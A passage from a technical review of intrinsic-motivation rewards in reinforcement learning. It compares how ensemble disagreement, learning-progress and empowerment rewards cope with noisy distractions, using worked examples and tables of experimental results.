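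N sets a floor for the reward, and the formula doesn't subtract the noise of a particular step. The program estimates N as a running average of the ensemble's squared errors over all its training data, so N is the same for a television and a quiet corridor. Those errors include the ensemble's own mistakes as well as noise, and Joseph and colleagues accept that N will tend to be too high. As in Plan2Explore, resistance to noise therefore depends on the ensemble's disagreement shrinking.

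The five predictors also train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. If they were tables of averages, they would agree about Box C after a single shared toss, even though they had learned very little about its bias. Neural networks with different starting weights usually keep disagreeing for longer, but how long depends on the training procedure as well as the amount of data. The predictors can therefore disagree too little when the agent is still uncertain, as well as too much when it is well informed.

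Joseph and colleagues found that approximating information gain more closely made exploration worse. Learning which of five equally likely predictors is right yields at most 2.32 bits of information. When each observation has hundreds of features, one imagined step can be enough to identify the right predictor, which leaves nothing to reward for the rest of the plan. CIG avoids this by comparing only the overall similarity of the predictors' disagreements at different steps, without their full directions. The resulting total is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information gain. When they removed this simplification in a maze task, the agent's coverage stopped growing early in training.

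They tested CIG on twelve tasks without any task reward, using the same underlying agent and five runs for every method. Seven tasks were clean, and five added action-triggered noise. The six rival rewards were:

- Plan2Explore, RND and ICM
- APT, which rewards states that are far from their nearest neighbors in a batch of experience
- E3B, which rewards features that the agent has not yet covered in the current episode
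- the product of the E3B and Plan2Explore rewards

In three of the noisy tasks, the agent explored small rooms in MiniGrid, and the score was the number of episodes in which it happened to solve the task. In AntMaze, the score was how much of a maze a four-legged robot reached. In the puzzle, it was how many of 512 button patterns a robot arm produced.

| Task | How the agent triggers noise | Result with noise |
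|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | Using the "drop" action recolors an orb | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, all others near zero |
| Locked room and key | Using the "drop" action recolors the floor in view | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, all others near zero |
| Blocked doors and hidden keys | Using the "drop" action recolors the floor in view | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, all others near zero |
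| AntMaze | Pushing one control past a threshold recolors the walls | CIG kept nearly all its coverage; Plan2Explore and the product lost some; the others stalled near the start |
| Button puzzle | Pressing the center button recolors the robot | CIG, Plan2Explore and RND kept most of their coverage; the product improved and finished first |

Across all twelve tasks, the paper estimates that CIG has more than a 79% chance of outscoring any given rival on a randomly chosen task. Without noise, APT solved the task with blocked doors about twice as often as CIG, but that lead disappeared when the experimenters added noise.

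CIG beat Plan2Explore in the noisy tasks, but it was also ahead in most of the clean ones, and in the clean version of the seven rooms it succeeded about ten times as often. The two rewards also use the same type of ensemble, so CIG's lead in the noisy tasks does not show that it filters noise better. The comparison with the other rewards is better evidence about noise. In MiniGrid, only the two rewards based directly on disagreement still worked when noise was present. Even multiplying disagreement by E3B was enough to remove this robustness. A small remaining disagreement can still give a large product if the other factor is large.

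Joseph and colleagues describe CIG and Plan2Explore as immune to the noise by construction, because disagreement vanishes for random transitions. That description is hard to reconcile with Plan2Explore's loss of coverage in AntMaze. The changing walls may have made the maze harder to model without attracting the agent, or the predictors may not have converged soon enough. Counting how often each agent triggered the colors would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenters acknowledge that the puzzle result is also unexplained.

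### How long noise can hold an agent

Disagreement is not guaranteed to ignore noise until the predictors converge, which can take a long time. A screen of 200 random black or white pixels has a total variance of 50, so the disagreement is about 50/n once each predictor has learned from n independent frames. If the disagreement for a room elsewhere is still 0.05, the screen gives a larger reward until each predictor has seen about 1,000 frames. With 100 times as many pixels, this would take about 100,000 frames.

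These figures apply when the predictors only have to learn an average. For static that changes at every step, each can predict 0.5 for every pixel, which is much easier than RND's task of matching a separate output for every new pattern. But the random colors in the CIG experiments stay until the agent triggers another change. Until then, the predictors have to copy a combination of colors that they may never have seen before, and small differences between their copies count as disagreement. This may partly explain why Plan2Explore lost coverage in AntMaze.

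Thus, while exact information gain ignores noise, ensembles only tend to do so once they have enough data, and only if their predictors can learn the average outcome and generalize to new noise.

Predictors can also agree when the agent still has something to learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys' movements follow physical laws but are extremely hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction error might never put them down. If the agent is instead rewarded for disagreement among five predictors, and all five are too weak to model the keys, they may settle on the same average prediction. The agent would then leave the keys as readily as it leaves a television.

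## Does paying for learning progress work better?

A program can compare a predictor with an earlier version of itself, rather than with other predictors, and reward the agent when the predictions improve. The agent does not need to know how noisy a television is, because the noise adds the same amount to its average error before and after learning and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. For example, if an agent's forecast at the three-channel television improves from 5 to 3, its average squared error falls from 10 to 6, so it earns 4 in total and nothing after that.

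In tests with noise, rewards for learning progress have usually done better than rewards for prediction error. Without noise, they have often done no better than other rewards, and they can be slow to start. The results depend heavily on how the program measures progress.

### Four formulas

One-step improvement goes back to Schmidhuber's work of 1991. The agent predicts an observation, trains on it, and then predicts the same observation again. The reward is

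r = L(x; θ_before) − L(x; θ_after),

where L is the prediction error, x is the observation and θ stands for the world model's weights. The program that Schmidhuber built at the time was less direct. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls that a second network learned to predict how much the first would change, and that this forecast set the controller's reward. Noise gives the first network wildly varying targets, but in the long run they hardly change it, and the second network could learn that.

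Compression progress measures improvement over everything the agent has ever observed:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Here h is the agent's whole history, and C is the number of bits the old or new compressor needs to reproduce it. A compressor that learns Newton's law of gravity, for example, needs fewer bits to record every falling apple. A dark room offers no progress because its record is already fully compressed, and a screen of static offers none because its record can't be compressed.

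The bit count includes the length of the compressor itself. A network that memorized 1,000 random digits would save 1,000 bits on the record but would need about as many to describe its new weights, so it would get no reward. The drawback is that the reward takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber suggests that a brain could store a lifetime of input at 100,000 bits per second, or about 3 × 10^14 bits, and an agent with such a record would have to run two compressors over all of it. In his design, the compressor runs in the background and rewards the agent whenever it finishes, possibly long after the action that led to the discovery.

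Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner introduced in 2007, looks only at recent errors. It divides the situations the agent can be in into regions and tracks the average error in each:

r = (average error in an earlier window) − (average error in a recent window).

If the average error in a region falls from 5 to 3, the reward is 2. The method averages each region separately because the earlier and later averages come from different observations. An agent that walked from a television into an empty corridor would make smaller errors without having learned anything, and with a single average over both places, it would be rewarded as if it had made progress.

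Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, proposed γ-progress, which needs neither regions nor a stored history. The program keeps a second copy of the world model whose weights slowly follow the current ones:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new.

The reward is the copy's error minus the current model's error on the same observation. With γ = 0.999 (this γ is not the discount factor), the copy trails the current model by about 1,000 updates, so the reward measures improvement over roughly that period.

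Kim and colleagues put their agent in the middle of a simulated room, where it could turn to watch one of four corners at a time. Some objects stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others behaved more like animals, chasing each other or hiding when the agent looked at them. The agent rewarded with γ-progress learned a better world model than agents rewarded with disagreement or RND.

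### Why it matters which observations the program scores

An agent nearly always gets better at predicting something it has just seen. Suppose it considers every bias of Box C's coin equally likely, presses the box and gets a 1. The probability it gives to a 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so its forecast improves by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, when scored on the 1 it just saw. But if the coin is fair, the same update makes its forecast of fresh tosses worse by 0.085 bits, because they now surprise the agent by 1.085 bits on average instead of 1 bit.

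The agent's update was reasonable because it improves the next forecast by 0.082 bits on average over all the biases the agent considered possible. It makes the forecast worse here only because the coin happens to be fair.

One-step improvement uses the first score, so it rewards the agent whichever digit comes up. If the agent weights every toss equally, this reward fades to about 1.44/n bits after n presses, twice the exact information gain. But many programs correct their predictions by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If an agent always moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward the latest digit, a 1 moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.55, which improves the score on that digit by 0.14 bits. The agent will keep receiving about that much reward per press forever, although its forecasts never get better. This helps explain why one-step improvement did worse than a random walk in Bhaskara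 and Wang's half-random grid.

Scoring fresh tosses removes this spurious reward. With γ-progress, the fixed-fraction agent would earn a slightly negative reward at Box C, because its slow copy predicts a little better than it does. The agent's forecast keeps jittering around 1/2, which adds about 0.013 to its squared error, while the slow copy averages out most of the jitter.

Chance can still look like progress in any short comparison. At the three-channel television, the squared error of a perfect forecast is 9, 0 or 9, and its averages over two separate windows of ten presses will typically differ by about 1.5 by chance. The error is as likely to rise as to fall, so the reward averages zero if the program keeps the sign of the difference, but is typically about 1.5 if the program takes the absolute value. Windows of 1,000 presses reduce this to about 0.15, but the agent must then press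 2,000 times before it gets its first reward.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues combine fresh observations with a learned average in their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The first is the world model. The second, the error model, looks at an observation and an action and predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. Training runs in cycles:

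1. The agent acts, and the program computes ε, the logarithm of the world model's mean squared error on the new observation. It adds ε to a short queue of recent errors.
2. The reward is r = g − ε, where g is the error model's prediction.
3. At the end of the cycle, the world model trains on the stored observations. The error model trains on the queue, which now holds errors from before the update.

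The program scores the new observation before the world model trains on it, so the agent doesn't get the unearned 0.415 bits. If the observation is pure noise, ε varies around its average, g learns that average, and the reward averages zero over many visits.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. Cutting an error from 4 to 2 gives a reward of 0.69, and so does cutting it from 0.004 to 0.002. If noise adds 100 to the first pair of errors, the same improvement lowers the total from 104 to 102 and gives a reward of only 0.02. LPM can therefore reward a tiny improvement where there is little noise more than a large one where there is a lot. If a model's error halved at every update, the reward would stay at 0.69 even after the remaining error had become negligible.

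Hou and colleagues link learning progress to information gain. Their reward is the average log error under the agent's earlier beliefs minus the log error of a model fitted to a set of data. They prove that this reward is at least IG/c, where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant, equal to n/2 for n observations with Gaussian noise. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also show that comparing the fitted model with a single earlier model instead can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information.

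They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that the two rise and fall together. Suppose an agent gives a 1% chance to an absurd hypothesis. Ruling it out yields about 0.01 nats of information, but the reward for doing so grows without limit as the hypothesis's error increases. The theorem also applies to a model scored on the data it was fitted to, whereas the program scores the model on new observations. The evidence that LPM resists noise therefore comes mainly from experiments.

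In the handwritten-digit task, LPM's rewards for the regular and the random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts a predicted variance, took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random pairs until then. EDT, which rewards observations that seem many steps away from anything earlier in the episode, gave higher rewards for the random pairs throughout training.

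The next test was a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. LPM visited 1,434 positions when one wall showed static, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the view whenever the agent stood idle. It had the highest coverage in both cases. Its average over these two conditions and a quiet maze was 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 in the quiet maze, just behind EDT's 1,276. LPM covered more of the maze with the static than without it, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

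Hou and colleagues compared LPM with six other rewards in the test with the simulated car and its noisy extra action. The table shows the percentage of position-and-speed bins the car visited, averaged over five runs. EME rewards large changes from one state to the next.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
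| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error (ICM-style features) | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

LPM lost the smallest share of its coverage to noise, but four other rewards covered more without noise. In the noisy version, LPM beat disagreement by six points, a small lead compared with the spread across LPM's five runs. Its lead over prediction error was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

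On three Atari games, each tested with and without random photographs, LPM scored highest in four of the six tests. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. EME was the best method in Space Invaders without photographs but lost its entire score when they were added. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million.

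### Looking for progress in the weights

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that prediction errors give only an indirect view of what a network is learning. Their reward (GMC) looks at the weights instead:

r = (1/√d) · Σ |g_i · m_i / s_i|.

The sum runs over all d weights. The gradient g_i measures how strongly the new observation would push weight i, and in which direction. The momentum m_i is a running average of earlier pushes, and s_i is a scale that keeps weights with large gradients from dominating the sum.

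Suppose a learnable pattern pushes a weight by +1 every time. The running average of these pushes approaches 1, and so does the product of gradient and momentum. Noise pushes the weight by +1 or −1 at random. If each update keeps 99.9% of the old average, as in the experiments, the random pushes nearly cancel and the average typically stays within a few hundredths of zero. The reward is about 0.02 per observation for noise, compared with 1 for the pattern.

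The agent can still get more reward from noise than from something it has mastered. The formula takes absolute values, so the 0.02 doesn't average out to zero. For a mastered, noise-free task, both the gradient and the momentum vanish, so the reward is even smaller. In the experiments, once the agent had learned the noise-free task, GMC chose it slightly less often than the noisy ones.

Blad and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose which images a network would train on. They divided ten classes of images into groups of one, two, three and four. In one version, each image received a random label from its group and kept it, so the network could in principle memorize every label. In the other, the label changed at random every time the image appeared, so up to 75% of the labels in the largest group were unpredictable.

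The table shows the network's average error over all of training, divided by its average error when groups are chosen at random. A value below 1 means the network learned faster than it did with random choice.

| Reward | Fixed labels, digits | Fixed labels, photographs | Changing labels, digits | Changing labels, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
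| Change in error | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gradient size | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| GMC | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With changing labels, the agent rewarded for prediction error spent too much of its training on the noisiest group. Agents rewarded for GMC or for the change in error avoided this but learned no faster than an agent that chose at random. With fixed labels, there was no noise to avoid, and the agent rewarded for prediction error did best.

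GMC was more useful in an environment that required real exploration. The agent had to pass through two to six rooms to reach a goal in the last one. It could see only a small area in front of it, so the model could not predict from the previous observation what a turn would reveal, even though the rooms were not random. Turning therefore worked like a noisy TV with a remote control. In the six-room version, an ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps turning and did hardly better than an agent without a bonus. When Blad and colleagues kept ICM's networks but replaced the prediction error with GMC, the agent solved the task. They ran each version 50 times but did not test LPM there.

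### Targets that keep moving

In a changing world, an agent can keep learning without its errors falling over time. Suppose a number rises by 1 at every step, and the agent always corrects half of its error. The error soon settles at 2 before each correction and 1 after it, and the number's next rise brings it back to 2. A reward based on comparing earlier and recent errors is then zero, since both are 2, while a reward for one-step improvement is positive at every step, since each correction takes the error from 2 to 1.

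Linke and colleagues found that rewards requiring improvement did worse when a target drifted. In their first experiment, an agent chose which of four numbers to predict, of which one was constant, two were noisy, and one drifted. Ideally, the agent would learn the constant number quickly, ignore the noisy ones once it knew their averages, and keep returning to the drifting one. The researchers tested a reward modeled on Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the change in average squared error between two overlapping windows. When the predictors corrected a fixed fraction of each error, only one of twelve window settings produced the right behavior. That setting used windows of about 1,000 steps, and until they filled, the reward was zero and the agent chose at random. When the predictors adjusted their own learning rates, no setting worked.

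In a second experiment, the numbers swapped roles after 50,000 steps, and again no window setting worked. The agent preferred the drifting numbers, as it should, only when the predictors learned too slowly to follow them well. Slowing the predictors raised the average error from 0.300 to 0.650.

This version of the reward used the absolute change in error, so it also rewarded the agent when errors rose. Keeping the sign does not always help. Linke and colleagues found that a reward that was positive when a prediction became less variable and negative when it became more variable performed poorly. Rewarding the size of the change in the weights worked better, provided the predictors adjusted their own learning rates. It gave the lowest error in the first experiment, 0.108, compared with 0.124 for the window-based reward. In a harder test with eight numbers, it beat random choice and every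 other reward.

### Slow starts and plateaus

An agent can't measure its progress in a place it has never visited, unless its model generalizes from similar places. Prediction error gives a reward on the first visit, while a window-based reward needs many visits before it gives any. This may be one reason LPM's car covered less ground than those of competing methods when there was no distracting noise.

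Progress can also come late. Suppose an agent's error in a room stays at 5 for 500 visits and then drops to 1 because the agent finds the pattern. The progress reward is zero until the drop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 4 at the end is worth 0.03 at the start, so the agent will probably leave for somewhere it can get rewards sooner and never find the pattern. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have stayed, but it would also have stayed if there were no pattern to find.

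Blad and colleagues point out that neural networks sometimes improve abruptly after a long plateau, and that their errors can rise before they fall. A reward for falling error would treat the plateau as a lack of learning and the rise as a loss of knowledge. They suggest that GMC could detect progress in such cases, because the weights may be changing steadily while the error stays level. Their experiments do not test this, since GMC and the change in error picked out the tasks in the same order.

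One of their runs comes fairly close. In it, one group of images was easy to improve on at first but hard to master. GMC briefly favored that group, moved on to others, and came back after about 35 passes through the training data, when it had little left to learn from the others. Its training included a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it still visited the group occasionally, and without those visits it could not have found out that the group had become worth studying.

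How long an agent should wait on a plateau depends on how often late discoveries happen. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study this for strings of bits in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They consider a search through increasingly complex explanations of a string, where a discovery is an explanation that shortens the string's total description. For two standard ways of drawing strings at random, they prove that the chance of another discovery roughly halves with each bit of complexity searched since the last one, so after ten bits without a discovery it has fallen by a factor of about 1,000.

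That proof involves running times far beyond any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three very simple programming systems, more than 2 billion in all, for up to 100,000 steps each. The expected remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last discovery grew. On this evidence, leaving after a long plateau is usually a good choice. But some strings have a long plateau followed by a large discovery, and an agent's surroundings are not drawn at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that phenomena such as the weather, which have regularities at many scales, could keep yielding discoveries for longer.

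### What people do

In 2008, Schmidhuber proposed an experiment in which people would rate their enjoyment while learning hidden patterns, to test whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. Alexandr Ten and colleagues ran a related experiment in 2021, in which people chose freely among several activities, including one that was impossible to learn. The models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress, though people also used their success rate to avoid activities that were too easy. Hou and colleagues cite this study as the inspiration for LPM.

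But people do not always resist noise. In a 2022 study by Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues, participants searching for rewards kept returning to a highly random region that had none. A model of an agent that seeks novelty fit their behavior better than a model of one that seeks information gain. Progress may be easier to track across a few separate activities than across the many connected states of an unfamiliar environment.

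## Does empowerment reward knowledge, ignorance or neither?

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what it later observes. An agent in a room with many exits has more empowerment than one in a locked cell, even if neither has anything left to learn.

In practice, though, a program often has to compute empowerment from the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. When those beliefs are well calibrated, the agent gains empowerment on average by learning about its actions. But an overconfident agent can gain empowerment by holding false beliefs about them.

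### A channel from actions to observations

Engineers rate a communication line by its capacity, the most information a sender can get through it per use. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the environment as such a line. The agent sends a message by choosing actions and receives it as a later observation:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the current situation, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the observation after the last action, and I is mutual information. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the possible sequences. An agent rewarded for empowerment receives E(s) in situation s. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) emphasize in *Empowerment* that the formula measures what the agent could do from s, whether or not the agent does it.

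In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so it can reach only three squares, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. The agent will therefore tend to keep away from corners.

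### Noise and the remote control

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the mutual information for a single action into two terms, H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s). The first is the variety of possible futures, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a television in the room shows 200 pixels of random static whatever the agent does, both terms rise by 200 bits, so the static adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Noise in the results of actions, such as that caused by a slippery floor, reduces empowerment.

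Action-triggered noise does add to empowerment, because the agent controls when the picture changes, though not what appears. Suppose the agent can press a remote control or not, and each press shows fresh static. The picture changes exactly when the agent presses, so the capacity is 1 bit. More pixels would not raise it, because the agent has only two choices. If each press instead picks one of three channels at random, the picture sometimes stays the same by chance, and the capacity falls to 0.47 bits. A remote with a working button for each of the three channels gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

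An agent rewarded for empowerment might therefore stay near a noisy television because the remote gives it one extra option. In the open part of the grid, a remote that produces fresh static would raise the number of distinguishable outcomes from five to six, and empowerment from 2.32 to 2.58 bits. But the agent would get the same reward without pressing the remote, and it would get more anywhere it could reach two extra squares.

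Empowerment still rewards the agent when there is nothing left to learn, so strictly speaking, it fails the noise test, although it rewards control rather than noise itself.

### The three boxes

In the three-box example, the agent's action is its choice of box and its observation is the digit. As before, A always returns 0, B's digit is fixed but unknown, and C's digit comes from a fresh toss of a fair coin. The channel from action to observation consists of the agent's own forecasts.

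While B is unknown, the agent expects a 1 half the time from either B or C, so the two boxes are interchangeable. The best mix is to press A 60% of the time and one of the others 40%. The digit is then a 1 with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Of this, 0.4 bits remain when the box is known. The difference is log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits.

| What the agent believes about Box B | Empowerment |
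|---|---|
| 0 or 1, with even odds | 0.32 bits |
| Always returns 1 | 1 bit |
| Always returns 0 | 0.32 bits |

If B returns 1, the agent can produce a 0 with A or a 1 with B, which gives a full bit. If B returns 0, it duplicates A, and only C's coin can produce a 1. The two cases are equally likely, so learning B's digit raises the agent's empowerment to 0.66 bits on average.

### Why honest learning helps on average

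Two unlabeled switches show the general reason. One turns a light on and the other turns it off, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It would have full control under either labeling, but averaging over the two gives even odds that the light will be on whichever switch it uses, so its empowerment is zero. After trying one switch, it knows what both do, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

In mathematical terms, capacity is convex in the channel. If w(h) is the weight the agent gives to hypothesis h, and p_h is the channel that h describes, then

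C(Σ w(h)·p_h) ≤ Σ w(h)·C(p_h).

The left side is the agent's empowerment now, and the right side is its expected empowerment after it learns which hypothesis h is true. The proof has two steps. If the agent keeps its mix of actions fixed, learning h can't reduce the average information that the outcome carries about the action, because knowing h can only make the outcome easier to interpret. Once the agent knows h, it can also choose the best mix of actions for h, which can't reduce this information and may increase it. Salge and colleagues give the corresponding inequality for an agent that learns more about the state of its surroundings.

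The guarantee holds only on average, and only according to the agent's own beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure Box B returns 1 has an empowerment of 0.76 bits. If B turns out to return 0, its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. The agent also gains no empowerment from learning facts that don't affect what its actions do, such as the pattern of a distant light that it can neither control nor use.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an agent that gains control by looking first. It is in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and it can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it sees the cue, left and right offer the same even odds of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After it sees the cue, it has three, or 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm first,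 it gets stuck there and its empowerment drops to zero.

This result depends on which observations count. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its position, so its three actions already lead to different observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that this puts empowerment at its maximum from the start. Visiting the cue wouldn't increase it, even though the agent still wouldn't know where the cheese was.

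### How a wrong model can inflate empowerment

Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, computed from what actions really do, from subjective empowerment, computed from what the agent believes they do. Objective empowerment passes the forgetting test because its formula doesn't include the agent's knowledge. If Box B returns 1, objective empowerment is 1 bit even for an agent that has never pressed it.

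Subjective empowerment passes the test if forgetting leaves the agent uncertain rather than mistaken. When an agent forgets Box B's digit and goes back to even odds, its subjective empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.32 if the digit was 1, and stays at 0.32 if it was 0. But suppose B returns 0 and a memory fault makes the agent certain that B returns 1. Its subjective empowerment rises from 0.32 bits to 1, although the box has not changed and the agent now knows less. Pressing B once would reveal the mistake, but the agent sees nothing to gain from pressing it because it is already certain of the answer.

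An agent can also become overconfident by generalizing from too little data. Suppose two buttons each show a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, so the agent has no control over the digit. It presses each button once and gets a 1 from the first and a 0 from the second. If it treats those results as certain, it will estimate that it has 1 bit of control. If it instead starts by considering every bias equally likely and applies Bayes' rule, it will predict a 1 with probability 2/3 from the first button and 1/3 from the second, and estimate 0.08 bits. Both estimates would shrink toward zero with more presses.

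### Scoring control on real outcomes

Computing the capacity exactly means searching over every sequence of actions. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this search with neural networks that learn from pixels. One network, the decoder q, sees the situation before and after a sequence of actions and guesses which actions the agent took. The estimate rests on the inequality

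I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log q(A | s, S′)].

If the decoder guesses perfectly, the right side equals the mutual information. Any error makes it smaller.

The decoder is tested on outcomes that really happened, so overconfidence lowers the estimate. Suppose an agent presses Box A or Box B equally often and both return 0. A well-calibrated decoder gives each box even odds, and the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A decoder that is 90% sure the agent pressed A gives an estimate of −0.74 bits. An agent that computes capacity from its own false belief that B returns 1 would get a full bit here. The protection is incomplete because a decoder can overfit its training data, and the last step of the method uses another network to predict empowerment in each situation.

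Mohamed and Rezende compared their empowerment estimates with exact values in small mazes of at most 400 states. In a two-room maze, the correlation was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked places correctly but were somewhat off in scale or level. The ranking matters most because the agent only needs to know which way to go.

Experiments in larger environments demonstrated the behavior but did not compare empowerment with other rewards. In a room with a key and a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. An agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to protect itself, and another learned to flee a predator.

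### Who pays for building the model?

Empowerment may reward an agent for having a good model without rewarding it for building one. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) traces this objection to Schmidhuber, who noted that earlier programs had assumed an accurate model. Salge and colleagues partly concede the objection, describing empowerment as "not designed to *explore*", since an agent that knows little about its surroundings may have no incentive to explore if it already has plenty of control where it is.

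The reply is that an agent needs an accurate model to control its future, so seeking control should also lead it to learn. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent that seeks control will look for the most controllable relations in the world, which are likely to be useful for many later goals.

How much empowerment encourages an agent to learn depends largely on whether its planner takes future learning into account. In the three-box example, such a planner predicts an extra 0.34 bits per step after the agent presses B. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to about 34 bits, which gives the agent a strong incentive to find out the digit. A planner that treats the agent's current beliefs as fixed predicts 0.32 bits per step whichever box the agent presses, so the agent has no reason to choose B.

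Mantiuk and colleagues tested an agent of the second kind on their small grid, which contains slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent plans with whatever model it has learned so far. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started, probably because of its initial forecasts. In a place it has never visited, it expects every action to be equally likely to lead anywhere, so it calculates its empowerment there as zero. Places it has visited always look better, even though it would gain control elsewhere by learning.

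In a grid world tested by Mantiuk and colleagues, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most but often slid off the ice into the lava. When they added empowerment to the reward, the agent explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per discovery.

The pixel-based agent, built on a method called Dreamer, explored the starting room when rewarded for empowerment but never got through the narrow exit. In other grids, where walls or balls moved at random, it roamed continually to keep its influence over what happened next. When rewarded instead for information gain, computed much like latent Bayesian surprise, it became fixated on the randomly moving walls. In later tests on new layouts with a task reward, agents trained on empowerment did better in random environments, while those trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable ones.

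Massari and colleagues got more favorable results for empowerment. They trained two predictors of the next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as input, and rewarded the agent for the difference between their errors. The difference is large when the action strongly affects the next observation. They compared this reward with a bonus for observations that a network reconstructs poorly after compressing them, and with no bonus. The table shows the average number of steps over ten runs before the agent could solve each task reliably. Runs that never succeeded count as 10 million steps.

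| Task | No bonus | Compression error | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms in a row | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a hidden key | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

Both bonuses helped greatly in the first task, where the compression-error agent was significantly faster. None of the differences in the second task was statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest. Massari and colleagues present this as evidence that empowerment can drive exploration about as well as information gain, but neither bonus is very close to the quantity it is meant to represent. Compression error is high for unfamiliar observations, much like the bonus in RND. The empowerment-inspired reward can rise because the predictor that receives the action has learned what actions do, or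 because the predictor that doesn't receive it has become worse. If the second predictor lost its training, the agent would earn more reward without having gained any control.

Another solution is to use a different reward for building the model. In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018), a curious agent first explores three connected rooms and trains a world model. A second agent then uses the finished model to estimate empowerment and learns to position itself near the doors. *What Is Worth Representing* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) instead redefines empowerment as control over the agent's internal representations. This reward favors concepts that expand the agent's future ability to model and plan. In the paper's simulations, it contributed more than exploration did to recovering an environment's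 structure and reusing it in new tasks.

### Empowerment in larger worlds

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment by having the agent practice skills. In each episode, one policy looks for a place with high estimated empowerment, and a second policy carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A classifier predicts which skill was used from what happened. The easier the skills are to tell apart, the higher the estimate for that starting place. Practicing skills therefore provides much of the learning that empowerment doesn't directly reward. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the first no longer reliably found good positions in the robot tasks.

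They tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After a billion steps without task reward, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier intrinsic reward reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered materials, made tools and avoided enemies, and early in training it built shelters.

The designers counted only changes to the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because full control over health would include a skill for losing it. Many achievements involve collecting or making things, so this choice may account for some of the lead over earlier methods.

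The choice also mattered for a simulated four-legged robot. When empowerment covered all 42 numbers describing the robot and a nearby ball, one version of the estimator gave high values to tiny movements that achieved nothing. In a continuous world without noise, any difference in position, however small, can count as a separate outcome, so capacity may have no upper limit. Such an agent is rewarded for neither ignorance nor useful knowledge.

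### Plasticity, the mirror image

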